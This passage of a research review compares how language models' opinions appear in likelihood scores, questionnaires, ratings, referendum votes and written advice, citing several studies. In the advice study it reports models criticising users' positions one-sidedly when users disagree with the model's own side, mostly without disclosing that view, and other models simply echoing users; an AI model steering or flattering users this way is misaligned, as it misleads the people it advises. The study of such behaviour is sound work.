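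For the two GPT-OSS models, the best fixed reply usually ranked first. This doesn't show that the models would write it, because ranking by total log-probability favours short texts, so a brief fixed reply can rank above the long answers that a model normally gives. Song and colleagues describe their score as lying between a questionnaire and free generation, and say that it does not capture how tendencies appear in freely written text.

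A set of fixed replies can also leave out the model's most common response. If every reply on the list takes a side, one of them will score highest even when the model almost always declines to take a side. The same happens when researchers keep only the probabilities of the option labels and rescale them. Researchers could detect the problem by first sampling replies from the model and checking what share of them resembles anything on the list.

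### From option letters to written answers

A model's likelihood scores can disagree with what it writes, even on a multiple-choice question. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues and compared the most probable option letter with the answer the model then wrote. The two differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals and replies that opened with a phrase such as "Sure" caused part of the gap. An example in the prompt could also distort the letter probabilities. When the prompt illustrated the answer format with "Answer: C", C was the most probable letter for the largest Llama 2 model about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

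In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to factual questions and reordered the answer options. Written answers were more stable than letter probabilities in the Gemma and Llama 2 models, where the two disagreed in 35 to 57 per cent of cases. In a Mistral model, where they disagreed in only 10 per cent, neither was clearly more stable. A researcher can therefore check how often the two agree on a sample of questions before relying on letter probabilities.

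These models are now old, and larger models in the same family already showed far less mismatch. But a high probability on the first token is still a poor guide to the text after it. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B assigned a probability of 0.995 to a single opening token on mathematics problems. When the researchers forced it to start with much less likely tokens, it solved the problems about as often. The 0.995 reflected how the model usually opens and had little bearing on its answer. An option letter is more closely tied to an answer than a word such as "Sure" is, so this problem may be smaller for opinion questions.

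Even when a model's option letter matches its written answer, the multiple-choice format may have influenced both. Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to give their opinion on each Political Compass proposition in free text, for example in a blog post. The prompts still required a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the responses and agreed with human annotators on at least 99 per cent of a sample. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed in free text, and no proposition changed from disagreement to agreement.

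Such a one-sided result suggests a question effect. If the multiple-choice format biased the models towards "agree", or the writing task biased them towards "disagree", we would see this pattern whatever their stances were. The test has no reversed propositions, so averaging can't remove the bias. Answers to balanced questions might have matched the free text more often, so this experiment is stronger evidence against unbalanced questionnaires than against questionnaires in general.

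GPT-3.5's free-text answers still contradicted each other across the ten writing prompts on 13 propositions, compared with 23 in multiple-choice form. Mistral's did so on 10, compared with 14. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend making "local" claims, such as how a model writes opinion pieces on a given topic, rather than "global" claims about its opinions.

### Ratings and written judgements on human rights

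A more recent study, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026), compared token probabilities with open answers to the same cases. It used 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for instance by making school leavers do three months of community service, and translated each into seven other languages. The models rated each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

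For the ratings, Samway and colleagues read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" and rescaled them, or took ten samples where the provider returned no probabilities. For the open answers, each model wrote five replies, and GPT-4.1 placed them on the same scale. The distributions of ratings and open answers were close for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B but far apart for Llama 3.3 70B in every language.

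Four computer science students also rated 20 of the English scenarios. This table shows how far some models' average scores were above (+) or below (−) the students' average.

| Model | Ratings | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +0.14 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 |

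Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick differ by only 0.10 points in their ratings but by 1.45 points in their open answers. Switching from ratings to open answers moved their scores in opposite directions, so a single correction for all models could not predict the open answers from the ratings. Llama 3.3 70B shows a different problem, because its two averages are only 0.16 points apart on these scenarios even though the distributions of its ratings and open answers differed greatly in the full test.

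Samway and colleagues stress that nine of eleven models differed significantly from the students in their open answers, while none did in their ratings. The average gap was also larger in the open answers, at 0.44 points compared with 0.22 in the ratings. But significance is a poor guide to the size of the gap for a single model. Mistral Medium 3 was further from the students in its ratings, where the difference was not significant, than in its open answers, where it was. The scale is also hard to apply. Two people who placed 100 of the open answers on it chose the same point only 56 per cent of the time, so GPT-4.1 may have placed some replies at different points from those the models would have chosen.

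### From a questionnaire to a ballot paper

A study can change the task while keeping almost the same format. In Switzerland, citizens vote on national proposals several times a year, and many also use Smartvote, an online questionnaire that compares their views with those of candidates. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave the Smartvote questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament, then had nine models vote on 48 real proposals from 2021 to 2026. The main analysis excludes one of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it refused almost every vote.

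On Smartvote, the other eight models agreed more with parties further to the left. The rank correlation between a party's position and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77, where negative values mean more agreement with the left. On the referendums, the average was +0.34, and most of the models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the left or the right (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55).

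That last result comes from eight models that gave similar answers to the questionnaire. When models differ so little, their differences cannot predict much, even if the questionnaire is valid. The change in the average pattern is better established, but it has several possible causes.

Barmettler prefers the explanation that models' answers support progressive principles but become cautious when a question involves real trade-offs. However, Smartvote also includes questions about specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. His Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against each policy, whereas the main referendum prompts contained only a short summary of each proposal. Adding arguments to the referendum prompts did not systematically change the votes.

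Part of the shift comes from a tendency to answer "no". Grok 4.20 voted "no" on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler calls this an aversion to change. But a "yes" always meant accepting the proposal, so the models could equally be favouring the word "no". Asking whether to keep the existing law would separate the two explanations.

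Models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcome on 97.9 per cent of the proposals. Barmettler argues that memorisation cannot explain the shift between parties, because memorising an outcome does not determine which party a model agrees with. But if the centrist parties were on the winning side more often than the others, a model that repeated the outcomes would look centrist. He found no significant drop in agreement with the outcome on votes held after a model's release, though two of the models had only eight such votes each.

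### From a forced choice to advice

A model's opinion matters most when someone asks it for help with a decision. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied this with six models and 220 contested questions, on topics from public policy and moral dilemmas to whether a small team should use one code repository or several. To find each model's side on a question, they asked it six times which of two positions it would choose if it had to. The models answered in writing, so this forced choice is not a likelihood score.

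In a fresh session, a user then said that they had been asked the question, that they were leaning towards one position, and that they wanted help thinking it through. In another session, the user leaned towards the opposite position. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that positive scores support the side the model had chosen. From the two replies they calculated

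own influence = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) / 2

ask influence = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when the user disagrees) / 2

If the scores are +3 and −1, the own influence is 1 and the ask influence is 2. In the invented example about elections, the two questions had average log-odds against elections of −1.2 and −2.8, and the same arithmetic gives the stance of −2.0 and the leaning of 0.8 towards "yes". Here the user's opinion is the factor that changes. The table gives results for 50 public policy questions. Its second column shows how strongly the models supported their side in the forced choice, out of 4.

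| Model | Forced choice | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.37 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |
| Ministral 14B | 2.84 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.76 | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.69 | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |

Grok and Muse both took strong positions when they had to choose. Grok then pushed its side on users, while Muse mostly gave no verdict and showed no measurable pull toward its side. Ministral, GPT and Qwen largely took the user's side. The strength of a model's forced choice is therefore a poor guide to how much its side will shape its policy advice. All six models argued convincingly for either side when asked to, so the differences don't come from an inability to argue one side.

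Across the full set of questions, the side a model chose affected its replies. When users leaned against that side, 46 per cent of replies criticised their position one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when users leaned towards it. Of the critical replies, 85 per cent did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Replies favoured the model's side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy questions.

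Pradhan and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activity of the three open-weight models to tell whether the user's position matched the side the model had chosen. For Ministral on public policy, the probe was right in 88 per cent of cases, against a baseline of 53 per cent, even though Ministral's replies almost always followed the user. The researchers then shifted this activity in the direction that normally accompanies the opposite judgement. Qwen's average reply moved from +1.29 to −1.76, Ministral's also changed sides, and Muse's barely moved. A random shift of the same size had little effect. The targeted shift changed almost nothing when the models were arguing for an assigned side.

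The intervention shows that this direction can change the advice, but not that it normally does. The full push was three times the natural difference between agreeing and disagreeing, and it garbled about half of Ministral's replies. A push half as large left nearly all of them readable and moved them the same way. Deleting the direction left the replies unchanged. This may be because the model also stores the same information elsewhere, as Pradhan and colleagues think, or because the advice does not depend on this direction in ordinary use.

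Grok's strong influence on policy may partly reflect a general tendency to reject proposals. Whichever side the user favoured, all its replies on student debt and drug pricing opened with "No." An earlier version also rejected nearly every Swiss proposal. Some of the questions, such as whether to cancel student debt, ask about a change to the status quo, so a tendency to reject proposals would look like conviction about the policy.

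### Artefact or partial view?

One reading of these results is that the questionnaire format produces the opinions. The model detects what a survey item is about and gives the answer that suits it, but does nothing similar when a user asks for help. Three findings support this reading. Answers became less consistent when the items were rewritten. Instruction tuning made answers more consistent only while the values were easy to recognise. In free text, answers changed from "agree" to "disagree" but not the other way.

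On the other reading, the model has a disposition, and each format shows part of it. Ministral's case is the clearest evidence, since the probe could detect its chosen side while its replies followed the user. The different rates of criticism also support this reading. The forced choice and the advice took place in separate sessions, so if the choice were only a product of its format, it should not predict which users receive criticism. But this evidence comes from written choices with reasons, and it doesn't show that the probability of an option letter would predict the same thing.

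Further support comes from a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, whose author signs as Tim. He used an existing set of 43,960 chat questions, each of which forces a trade-off between two values, such as "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint". An automatic grader had scored how strongly the replies expressed each value. Tim gave every value a strength θ for each model, using the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies chess ratings:

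P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B)))

Tim estimated the strengths from 90 per cent of the comparisons and predicted the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4 per cent for o4-mini to 88.1 per cent for Grok-4, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a small test with 20 pairs of values, the rankings also predicted better than chance which value four of the models would favour in longer conversations. He had picked models that were fairly predictable and pairs with large expected differences, so the result shows only that strong preferences can carry over. He also predicted chat behaviour from other chat behaviour, which is evidence that the models have dispositions but not that questionnaires can find them.

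Both readings can be right, for different models and different issues. Röttger and colleagues found some propositions on which a model took the same side under every prompt, and others on which its answers looked like draws from a range of opinions. The size of a preference probably matters. Grok-4's strengths for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" were 7.10 apart, which corresponds to a probability of over 99.9 per cent that it picks the stronger option. GPT-4.1-mini's were 1.73 apart, which corresponds to 85 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini was also the least predictable of the four models in the longer conversations, which Tim attributes to its smaller differences. But even a strong preference will not predict a model's advice if training has taught the model to keep it out, as Muse's replies on public policy suggest.
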